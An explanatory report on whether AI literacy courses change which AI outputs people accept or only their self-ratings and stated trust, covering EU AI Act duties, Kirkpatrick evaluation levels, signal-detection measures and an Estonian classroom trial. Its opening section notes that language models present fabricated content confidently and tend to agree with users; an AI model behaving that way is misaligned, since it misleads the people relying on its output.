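# Whether AI literacy instruction changes reliance on AI or only stated attitudes

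## What AI literacy courses teach and what reliance means

AI literacy instruction teaches non-specialists how artificial intelligence systems work, where they fail, and how to use and check them. Employers, schools, governments and armed forces offer it hoping that people who understand these systems will accept their good output and reject the bad. A course can teach this material well without changing which output people accept.

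Suppose a staff officer finishes a two-day course of this kind. She has learned that language models make things up, she passes the quiz, and she writes on the feedback form that she will check everything from now on. A week later, a colleague hands her a one-page summary that a language model wrote of a forty-page engineering report on a river crossing. The summary reads well, but it gives the bridge's load limit as 70 tonnes, while an annex to the report gives 40. Her brief is due in an hour. Her instructors can't tell from the quiz or the form whether she will open the annex.

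A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes an answer by adding one likely word or word fragment at a time, and its developers train it further to give useful replies. It summarizes a report the same way, even when it has the full text, so a figure from the wrong table can fit the sentence as well as the right one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and that they cannot yet reliably signal how uncertain an answer is. Readers then mistake fluency for accuracy. Models also tend to agree with the user, so an error that matches what the user already expected looks like confirmation. Better models make fewer mistakes, but someone who has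 read fifty sound summaries has little reason to check the fifty-first against the report.

### What the courses contain

AI literacy courses have no standard syllabus, but the European Commission has told employers the minimum a programme should cover. *Article 4*, a page from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reproduces this guidance. Staff should learn what AI is, how it works, which systems their organisation uses, and what opportunities and dangers come with them. The employer should then adapt the teaching to the risks of the particular system and to what staff already know. For employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, the Commission says only that they should be told about the specific risks, such as hallucination (output that a model makes up).

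Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends in its *AI literacy* guidance that the content be built up in stages. Everyone starts with basic terms, some history, an overview of machine learning and language models, and general risks, perhaps through role play. The next stage covers the technical details and legal classification of the organisation's own systems, followed by training for particular roles.

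Neither outline covers checking AI output in much detail. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief from the think tank interface, goes further and proposes that everyone in an organisation should know that outputs are fallible. People who must use AI in their jobs would also learn how their own systems fail, how to interpret and verify output, how to word prompts so that the model returns something useful, and when to escalate a problem. Those who oversee high-risk systems would learn to recognise a malfunction and override the system.

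A typical course covers how models work, their limits, prompting, checking, and law and ethics. The mix varies a good deal, which matters because prompting improves the output and gives people more reason to use it, while checking is what would save the officer's brief. Velasco and colleagues complain that corporate training leans towards productivity, and that staff can become fluent at prompting without learning to notice misleading output.

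### Knowledge, stated attitude and reliance

A quiz measures the officer's knowledge, and a questionnaire about her trust, confidence or intentions records her stated attitudes. Reliance is the observable act of accepting or rejecting an AI output. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that over-reliance is something a person does, whatever the person feels.

People's attitudes to an AI system can differ from how they act on its advice, whether they trust it or distrust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, describes people who trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice, and people who distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues list reasons for relying on AI that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. The officer with an hour left may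 therefore forward the page even if she is as sceptical as she indicated on her feedback form.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance more broadly, to include giving AI a task it should not handle at all, such as an ethical judgement with no agreed right answer. The narrower definition is easier to test because experimenters can count the wrong answers people accept, but it leaves out much of what people now ask chatbots about.

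Courses pay less attention to under-reliance, though it is also a problem. If the summary had been correct and the officer had thrown it away and spent her hour writing a new one, the course would have made her slower and no more accurate. A lesson that only frightens people can have this effect. An evaluation therefore has to separate general caution, which researchers measure with c, from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which they measure with d′.

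Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it oneself, is one of several causes of over-reliance. The officer shows automation bias if she never opens the annex because the summary came from a computer. If she opens it, misreads a table and passes the 70 tonnes on, she has still accepted a wrong output, but a lecture on trusting machines too much would not have helped her, because what she lacked was knowledge of bridges.

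Agreement with the AI is weak evidence of any of this. The officer might have believed in the 70 tonnes before she saw the summary, in which case her agreement doesn't show that the model influenced her. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that counted only measures such as agreement or changed answers, and kept 22 papers from 729 search results. Participants were novices in 20 of those papers and had relevant expertise in only 2, so even the better-measured research provides little direct evidence about professionals judging material in their own field.

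### Four levels of evaluating a course

Trainers have older terms for the same problem. In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in training evaluation, proposed judging a course by four kinds of outcome, now called the Kirkpatrick levels.

| Level | What the evaluator looks at | The officer's AI course |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the course and found it useful | The feedback form on the last afternoon |
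| Learning | Knowledge, skills and attitudes at the end of the course | A quiz on how models fail, a trust questionnaire, or an exercise with a seeded error (a wrong output that the instructor inserts on purpose) |
| Behaviour | Conduct on the job | Whether she opens the annex three months later, with nobody testing her |
| Results | Effects on the organisation | Fewer wrong figures in the briefs that reach the commander, at a tolerable cost in time |

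At the second level, an evaluator who reports a gain in learning may mean a better result on a quiz, a questionnaire or a seeded-error exercise, though only the exercise involves accepting or rejecting anything. A good result in the exercise still falls short of the third level, because in a classroom the officer has time to check and probably suspects that there is something to find, neither of which is true at her desk.

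### Who asks for AI literacy, and what they ask

The widest legal duty on AI literacy comes from the EU's AI Act, which defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers (organisations that develop AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them) to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient (but undefined) level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

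The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators explained in a recital that a stringent obligation would not suit every kind of organisation and had burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission had proposed dropping the direct obligation on companies, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the form of "support", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

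National market surveillance authorities enforce the article. Talent24h's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, a Spanish news report, says they will start supervising in August 2026 and that penalties depend on each state's own rules. Inspectors could ask mostly for paperwork. The Bundesnetzagentur requires no certificate or standard course, but it recommends that organisations record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who attended, and that they regularly assess whether it met its objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially where harm results. Even under the older, stricter wording, employers had no obligation to measure what employees knew, according to the Commission's answers on the AESIA page.

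The Act requires more for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring. Deployers must adequately train the people who oversee these systems, and under Article 14 overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is again a state of mind, but under the same article overseers should also be able to disregard or override an output. The Omnibus postponed these duties without changing their content, as Velasco and colleagues note. According to Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

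None of this necessarily applies to the staff officer, because the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Her own ministry provides her course, as in the United States, where the Defense Department has an AI education strategy.

Outside the EU, governments promote AI literacy more than they require it of employers. Velasco and colleagues describe an American executive order that works through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships and does not require employers to take part. The British government wants to train 10 million workers by 2030 and gives a digital badge to those who complete its short courses. China has made AI teaching part of primary and secondary school, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils. The EU has also turned to education, with a framework for schools that the Commission developed with the OECD. According to PubAffairs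 Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD*, the framework has four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. In November 2026, education ministers called on member states to equip people of all ages to use AI effectively, critically and responsibly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026).

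Velasco and colleagues find no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, meets the requirement in Article 4. They are arguing in a policy brief for a new framework and a validated way to measure learning, so the lack of evidence helps their case. They also use the article's older requirement, a "sufficient level" of literacy. But they give specific reasons: courses aim at productivity, no body vouches for their quality, and the validated tests of AI literacy come mostly from work with students and the general public. Under the amended article, an employer can comply by taking reasonable measures, whatever their effect, which leaves employers and researchers to find out whether the measures work.

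### From the course to conduct at work

Several steps have to succeed for a course to improve a brief, and each can fail even if the one before it succeeds. The course has to produce knowledge, and that knowledge has to change attitudes and confidence in a useful direction. The direction is not obvious. The officer may trust the summary less because she knows that models fabricate, or she may feel so sure of spotting a fabrication that she reads faster. She then has to decide whether to accept or reject a particular output. At work, she has to keep making that decision for months, under deadlines, with models that may have changed since the course.

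At first glance, the step from knowledge to decision looks the weakest. Knowing that language models sometimes invent figures doesn't help the officer tell a wrong summary from a correct one, because it applies to both. It can only make her warier of both. To reject the 70 tonnes and keep the rest of the page, she needs a way to check the figure, such as the annex, or enough engineering knowledge to find the number odd. A course can show her where to look and make her practise looking, but it cannot give her the hour she needs to do it.

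Some measures, such as a commander's order that every figure in a brief carry a page reference, may change what officers do without teaching them anything about language models. If a unit introduces such an order in the same month as an AI literacy course, and wrong figures become rarer, the course will probably get the credit.

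## Measuring reliance: general caution and the ability to tell good advice from bad

To find out whether a course changed which AI answers people accept, experimenters choose problems whose correct answers they already know. They show each participant an AI answer to every problem, making sure that some of the AI answers are wrong, and the participant accepts or rejects each one.

Suppose the staff officer gets twenty machine-written summaries, ten accurate and ten with a deliberate error, and accepts eight of the accurate ones and three of the faulty ones. Her hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice she accepts, here 0.8. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice she accepts, here 0.3. F measures her over-reliance, and 1 − H measures her under-reliance.

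An evaluation needs both rates, because someone who rejects all advice has an F of zero and so shows no over-reliance. But researchers often measure only one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and 8 reported under-reliance.

### What d′ and c measure

The terms come from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for people such as radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft. When applied to advice, the theory supposes that AI answers vary in how plausible they seem to a person. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. The person accepts every answer above a certain level of plausibility and rejects the rest.

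In the standard version, the plausibility of right answers follows a bell curve, and that of wrong answers follows another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and is zero when both look the same to the person. The person accepts answers whose plausibility is above a decision threshold, c, measured from the midpoint between the curves. They accept readily if c is negative and reluctantly if it is positive.

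Experimenters can't see plausibility, but they can work back to it from H and F. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

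The formulas for d′ and c follow from the two curves. If the midpoint between the curves is zero, the right-answer curve centres on d′/2 and the wrong-answer curve on −d′/2. H is the share of the right-answer curve above the threshold c, so z(H) = d′/2 − c. F is the share of the wrong-answer curve above the threshold, so z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

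For the officer, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so her d′ is about 1.37 and her c about −0.16. If a course made her more suspicious but taught her nothing about spotting errors, her d′ would stay at 1.37 and her c would rise to, say, 0.5. She would then accept 12% of the faulty summaries instead of 30%, but also only 57% of the accurate ones instead of 80%. The course would look successful if only the faulty summaries were counted. A course that taught her to check well might instead lead her to accept 90% of the accurate summaries and 15% of the faulty ones, which would raise her d′ to about 2.3 and barely change her c.

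Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection to study people who oversee AI. They treat an error in the output as the signal, so catching one counts as a hit. Treating correct output as the signal instead would leave d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of c, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one follows.

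### When caution helps

The best threshold for accepting AI advice depends on how good the AI is and how good the person is without it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, derived this from a mathematical model and then examined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a neutral threshold is best. Accepting more advice helps a person who is less accurate than the AI and can hurt one who is more accurate.

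The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. When participants' own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases if it was right and in 20% of cases if it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were barely more accurate than chance. Participants in that task would have done better by accepting the AI's answer more often, so a course on the dangers of AI could have made them less accurate.

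This reasoning gives every mistake the same weight. For the officer, passing on a wrong load limit is far more serious than spending an hour rereading a correct report, so she has good reason to set a higher threshold than the one that would maximise her share of correct decisions.

### Other measures of reliance

Researchers use several other measures, each of which leaves something out.

| Measure | What the researcher calculates | What it hides |
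|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | Whether the person used the advice well or knew the answer anyway |
| Agreement percentage | Share of final answers that match the AI's | Whether the AI was right |
| Switch percentage | How often people change their first answer to the AI's | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the AI's: (final − first) ÷ (advice − first) | Whether the AI's number was any good |
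| Relative AI reliance | Where the first answer was wrong and the AI right, how often the person adopts the AI's answer | How the person handles wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Where the first answer was right and the AI wrong, how often the person keeps it | How the person handles right advice |

Final accuracy is the most common measure, appearing in 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. It can stay the same while people's mistakes change completely, for instance if a lesson prevents as many wrong acceptances of AI advice as it causes wrong rejections. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this argument about AI interfaces, saying that measuring accuracy and agreement doesn't show whether a design has moved the user's threshold.

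Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are newer measures that count only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's disagreed, so they leave out people who accept an answer they already believed. Berger and colleagues restrict H and F in the same way. In a task with two possible answers, their H therefore equals relative AI reliance and their F equals one minus relative self-reliance. Because of this restriction, their d′ and c are not comparable with values from experiments that count every acceptance.

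This restriction drops the cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, although an AI that confirms a mistake may be the reason the person doesn't check further. It also requires a first answer, which people often don't have. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) points out that students may consult the AI before they have formed any view. Asking for a first answer may itself change reliance, since it makes people think before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", a family of techniques meant to do this, among the interventions that improved reliance.

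### A four-minute lesson in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both kinds of mistake after a lesson. In October 2024, 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19, in their last year of school, took part online. Nineteen, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely. The text included screenshots of real errors, such as ChatGPT naming a statesman as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The taught group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the control group 0.9 minutes.

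All the pupils then tackled eight puzzles from a mathematics contest for children four or five years younger. Under each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The researchers picked wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. In one puzzle, a boy believes his clock is five minutes fast and concludes that the time is 12:00. His clock must show 12:05, but ChatGPT began by saying it showed 11:55.

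The pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they rejected it, they chose among four other answers, so a pupil who rejected a correct answer from ChatGPT could not get that puzzle right.

Puppart (2025), in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian-language thesis on the same trial, counts the lesson as effective only if the taught group accepted significantly less wrong advice than the control group and did not reject significantly more right advice. The lesson met neither condition. Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′ or c, so everything below the first two rows of this table is calculated from their published group averages.

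| | Control group (17 pupils) | Taught group (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Under-reliance: rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| H | 0.809 | 0.632 |
| F | 0.559 | 0.487 |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| Correct accept-or-reject choices | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The rise in under-reliance is statistically significant (p = .025), but the fall in over-reliance is not. Pupils who read the lesson still rated their knowledge of how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely higher than the control group did. The two groups' ratings hardly differed on ChatGPT's limitations, the subject most relevant to catching errors. Puppart's thesis combines the three ratings into one score, on which the gain just misses significance (p = .053). A course evaluator who relied only on the ratings for understanding and use could have reported a success.

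### What the small sample can show

The trial had too few pupils to show that the lesson had no effect on over-reliance. The published averages and their spread are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The paper's p value of .236 for this comparison fits a one-sided test for a fall; a two-sided test would give about .47. Settling the question would take a much larger sample. Puppart and Aru cite earlier trials that found short texts reduced over-reliance.

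The evidence that the lesson changed pupils' threshold (c) is stronger than the evidence that it changed their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′). A rough calculation that treats all 288 choices as independent puts the change in c between 0.06 and 0.66, so some added caution is likely. It puts the change in d′ between −0.96 and +0.25, a range that includes no change. Each pupil's eight choices are probably related, so the true ranges may be wider.

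Ideally one would calculate d′ for each pupil and average the results, but four answers of each kind are too few for that. Nine pupils accepted all four right answers, so their H is 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. With so few items, though, the correction would largely determine the result.

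Puppart's thesis suggests that reading about ChatGPT's errors led pupils to adopt a rule of thumb along the lines of "if you don't know, don't trust it". Puppart and Aru doubt in their preprint that a general aversion explains the result, because it should have lowered over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall, by seven points, and the sample is too small to rule out a larger fall. If the lesson had shifted c from −0.51 to −0.15 and left d′ unchanged, over-reliance would have dropped to about 42% and under-reliance would have risen to about 30%. The observed rates, 49% and 37%, are both slightly higher, but chance could easily account for the difference. The thesis therefore has the better explanation, or at least one that the data don't contradict.

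The lesson also didn't make the pupils take longer over their decisions, as both groups spent about a minute and a half on each choice. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. However, pupils who spent longer on the right answers also tended to reject more of them. Extra time was therefore associated with rejecting answers in general, which isn't evidence that slower pupils judged better. Another possible explanation, given in the thesis, is that more able pupils quickly recognised the right answers to the easier puzzles.

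Many of the pupils could not solve the puzzles on their own. After rejecting a wrong answer, they picked the right one from the four remaining options in 22 of 69 cases (32%), when blind guessing would have given 25%. They got about 43% of all eight puzzles right, whereas accepting every ChatGPT answer would have given them 50%. Puppart argues that they could still have noticed errors in ChatGPT's reasoning without being able to solve the puzzles, which is true of the clock puzzle. The trial had no round without advice, so it can't show how much each pupil knew beforehand. In the experiments in *Interacting with fallible AI*, by contrast, participants did one session with AI advice and one without.

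Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which removed hurried readers from the taught group but not from the control group. If anything, this should have favoured the lesson. The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than people would put up with from a tool they use every day. At that error rate, extra caution does little harm. If ChatGPT had been right nine times in ten and the pupils had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, the control group would have made the correct choice 77% of the time and the taught group 62%. But pupils who had seen mostly good answers might have accepted more of them.

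## What courses change in test scores, self-ratings and stated trust

The Estonian pupils who read the lesson rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher than the control group did, but they were no better at choosing which of its answers to accept. Most course evaluations rely on self-ratings like these. A few also include a knowledge test, and its results often differ from the self-ratings.

### Two ways to measure AI literacy

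In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers rated themselves by marking, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with 15 statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". They also took a scored test of 25 multiple-choice questions. One question asked which of four classroom tasks called for a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The best answer was brainstorming new costumes for characters in a video game, and the wrong answers included writing a step-by-step strategy for winning the game.

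Teachers who rated themselves highly scored only slightly better than the others. The correlations between parts of the self-rating scale and parts of the test ran from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.24, the ratings account for only about 6% of the differences in scores. Short questionnaires are imprecise, which lowers any correlation, but correcting for this raises the highest figure only to about 0.3. Differences in subject matter don't explain much either, because Zhang and colleagues designed both instruments around the same framework of concepts, use, evaluation and ethics.

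Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared self-ratings with test scores and found an average correlation of 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. The evidence is thin because all three studies come from one German research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire, and the published correlation and p value in the largest study are inconsistent. Flawed tests probably don't explain the low correlation. In one of the smaller studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) built a 51-question test from an initial pool of 282 questions and gave it to 514 adults. Scores correlated 0.58 with another knowledge test and 0.04 with self-ratings.

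Self-rating scales are still more common than tests. A 2024 review by Lintner identified 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings, though researchers have written several new tests since.

Scored tests are also limited, because they measure only what their writers chose to ask. Zhang and colleagues complain that some existing tests are so technical that teachers may fail them for not knowing the jargon. A test can also be too general to detect what a course taught. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that trainees on a Navy-linked course improved on quizzes about each unit but not on general AI literacy tests. Still, test scores seem to have some bearing on practical work. Verí describes a study of 83 people in which a test of knowledge about generative AI predicted performance on tasks done with AI better than participants' ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT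 did.

### How much people gain from a course

Two meta-analyses report large average gains from AI education in schools. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), which covers 16 articles, finds a gain of 0.89 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.24. If that is right, the average pupil who has taken an AI class is ahead of about 81% of pupils who haven't. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, which covers 64 studies from 2019 to 2023, reports a similar gain of 0.90.

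Gains this large are unusual in education, and how much they mean depends on what the original studies counted as a gain and whom they compared. Jones reviewed 39 studies that measured AI literacy in higher-education students and found that they relied largely on self-report and seldom used objective tests.

Questionnaire gains from single courses tend to be smaller. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning*, a 2026 study, compared conventional instruction with learning by experience. Average AI literacy scores rose from 3.64 to 3.86 right after conventional instruction, about a third of a standard deviation, and attitudes to AI improved by a similar amount. The group that learned by experience gained less on AI literacy, and its attitudes did not reliably change.

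AI literacy courses do not always improve the scores most relevant to their purpose. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested whether a lesson in which people play the part of a language model changes how AI persuades them. The trained group scored higher than the control group on an AI literacy scale, 55.2 against 51.4, with the largest differences on data and on programming AI. The groups hardly differed on the two items about AI persuasion.

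An experiment by Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, shows why a control group matters. They randomly assigned 605 American adults to an interactive web tutorial, a plain PDF version of it, or no tutorial. Each tutorial covered one of four topics: how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, diversity, fairness, or language models. Before and after, participants rated themselves on 18 statements and answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases. In one case, a company screens CVs with an AI system it trained on ten years of past applications, and participants had to say which candidates the system was likely to disadvantage.

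On the topic of datasets, people who used the interactive tutorial raised their share of correct answers from 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 points. People who had no tutorial gained 12 points, from 46% to 58%, presumably from taking the first test and thinking about it. Across all four topics, the interactive group finished only about 4 points ahead of the group with no tutorial after adjusting for starting scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. The interactive tutorial did seem to help with questions about topics participants had not studied, where the group with no tutorial did markedly worse.

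The results for language models, the topic closest to the officer's problem, give the most reason to doubt self-ratings. Test scores fell somewhat in all three groups, including the one that had read nothing, so the later questions were probably harder and there is no reason to think the tutorial did harm. But the interactive group's average self-rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77, and the PDF group's rose by 0.15. Both groups came away more confident about AI, with no sign on the test that they understood language models better.

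Zhang and colleagues' survey of teachers raises a similar worry. They grouped the teachers into profiles based on how their self-ratings compared with their test scores. Among the 186 who had taken some AI literacy instruction before, the largest profile, 75 teachers, rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. No profile showed this mismatch among the 102 without such instruction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier instruction goes with better-balanced self-assessment, partly because only the group without instruction had a profile of teachers who were low on both measures. Their results support the reading that earlier instruction goes with overconfidence at least as well. The survey can't show whether instruction caused the mismatch, because teachers who chose to take a course may have been more confident to begin with.

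### What evaluators of professional courses look at

The best count of course outcomes for workers and people training for a profession comes from healthcare. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 courses with about 2,160 learners and sorted the outcomes by an expanded version of the Kirkpatrick levels. Many courses appear in more than one row.

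| Level | Courses with such evidence, out of 27 | What the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 19 | Satisfaction, or a feeling of having learned something |
| Learning: attitudes | 21 | Confidence, interest, belief in the value of AI |
| Learning: knowledge and skills | 6 | A test or a practical task |
| Behaviour | 2 | Using the new skills at work |
| Results | 0 | None |

The review reports a control group for only one of the 27 courses, a two-day virtual course that used 29 people on a waiting list as controls. The two courses with behavioural evidence had 15 and 3 participants, and the behaviour consisted of things like starting an AI project, doing AI research or applying for a PhD. These are reasonable aims for a course, but they don't show whether a doctor rejects a wrong output.

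The review covers studies up to August 2024. For studies that reported statistics, it lists only the significant results, so it probably understates how often courses changed nothing. Hospitals have since run longer courses, but have not necessarily measured more outcomes. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* evaluates a 56-hour hospital course by surveying a single group before and after. It observes that most evaluations stop at satisfaction, but it places staff's intentions to apply what they learned at Kirkpatrick's third level. Those intentions belong at the second level because they are stated attitudes.

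### Does liking a course predict using it?

Enjoyment ratings on feedback forms are a poor guide to whether people will apply a course. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger et al., 1997) covered 34 studies of workplace training in general. How much people enjoyed a course correlated only 0.07 with what they later did on the job. How useful they judged it to be correlated 0.18, slightly more than their scores on a knowledge test at the end of the course, at 0.11. Even a correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3% of the variation in behaviour.

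An evaluator should therefore ask the officer whether the course was useful rather than whether she liked it, but her answer will still provide little information about the annex. Staff may also call an AI course useful because it taught them prompting, and their rating could then predict more use of AI but not more checking.

*Transfer of Training* (Blume and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 89 studies, found that cognitive ability, conscientiousness, motivation and a supportive workplace all predicted whether people used their training. Correlations were consistently higher when the same person supplied the measures of both the predictor and the use of training on the same occasion. Surveys that ask staff to rate a course and also report how much it has changed their work may therefore overstate the link between the two.

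### Why stated trust is a weak guide to reliance

Many AI courses aim to change trust, which evaluators measure with questionnaires. Verí reports that scores on a three-question trust scale changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, but that intention was self-reported too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a French classroom study, found that pupils' self-reports did not predict how they handled a language model's answers.

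One reason is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Zhang and colleagues' scale includes the statement "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", and few teachers would want to disagree with that. The pressure to agree is probably strongest on the last afternoon of a course, when the officer has spent two days hearing that she ought to be careful.

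Questionnaires also measure attitudes to AI in general, while reliance consists of particular decisions. This mismatch weakens the link between attitudes and conduct. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women about contraception and then followed them for two years. The women's attitude to birth control in general correlated 0.08 with whether they used the pill in that period, while their attitude to using the pill themselves over those two years correlated 0.57. Similarly, an officer may sincerely distrust language models and still see nothing wrong with a particular page about a bridge from a colleague.

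If she has always forwarded one-page summaries without opening the source, she may also do so again out of habit, without making any decision that her attitude could influence.

Even a better-worded trust question would produce a single score from low to high, which at best can track a person's decision threshold (how readily she relies on AI) but not her discrimination (how well she tells correct AI output from incorrect).

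Questions about what people do when they check seem to work better than questions about trust. Verí describes a 13-item self-report scale of critical thinking in AI use, which covers verification, motivation and reflection. People who scored higher on it judged more accurately whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. This is the best result for self-report in Verí's review, but it compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a course that raises someone's score will make them more accurate.

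Even questionnaires about reliance can measure something else. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 American students and classed about a third of them as "strategic" users, who use AI deliberately and evaluate its output. These students scored lowest on the outcome measures, but Hossain points out that those measures consisted largely of statements about achieving things with AI. A student who used AI sparingly could only score low. The categories also rest on students' own accounts, so the study doesn't show whether strategic users catch more errors.

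### Lower AI literacy and the wish to use AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to Artificial Intelligence*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. They first saw the pattern in survey data from 27 countries and then in studies of individuals. For example, American students with lower AI literacy reported using AI more for their assignments.

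The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, particularly when it does something they think of as human, such as giving emotional support. People with lower literacy rated AI's abilities and ethics lower than people with higher literacy did, but were keener to use it. For tasks without this human quality, such as analysing test results, people with higher literacy were keener to use AI.

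Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI and reported use, but not how often people with lower literacy accept wrong answers, so their finding is not evidence of over-reliance. Someone eager to use a chatbot may still check everything it writes, and someone who avoids chatbots may believe a summary that a colleague made with one.

A course will not necessarily make people less keen to use AI, either. In Woods and colleagues' review, three courses increased learners' willingness to use AI and one left it unchanged, and the review lists none that reduced it. People who already know a lot about AI differ in many ways besides knowledge from people who have just taken a short course, and a course that presents AI as an opportunity may raise enthusiasm faster than it makes AI seem less magical.

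The kind of knowledge may matter too. Verí cites a survey of 800 Israeli adults in which people who knew more about AI's effects on society, and about how to judge the information it produces, trusted generative AI less. Woods and colleagues report that two thirds of introductory courses for health workers offered an introduction to AI, but only a third covered its safe use in clinical practice or how to appraise and evaluate it.

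## How knowledge of AI relates to reliance and to confidence

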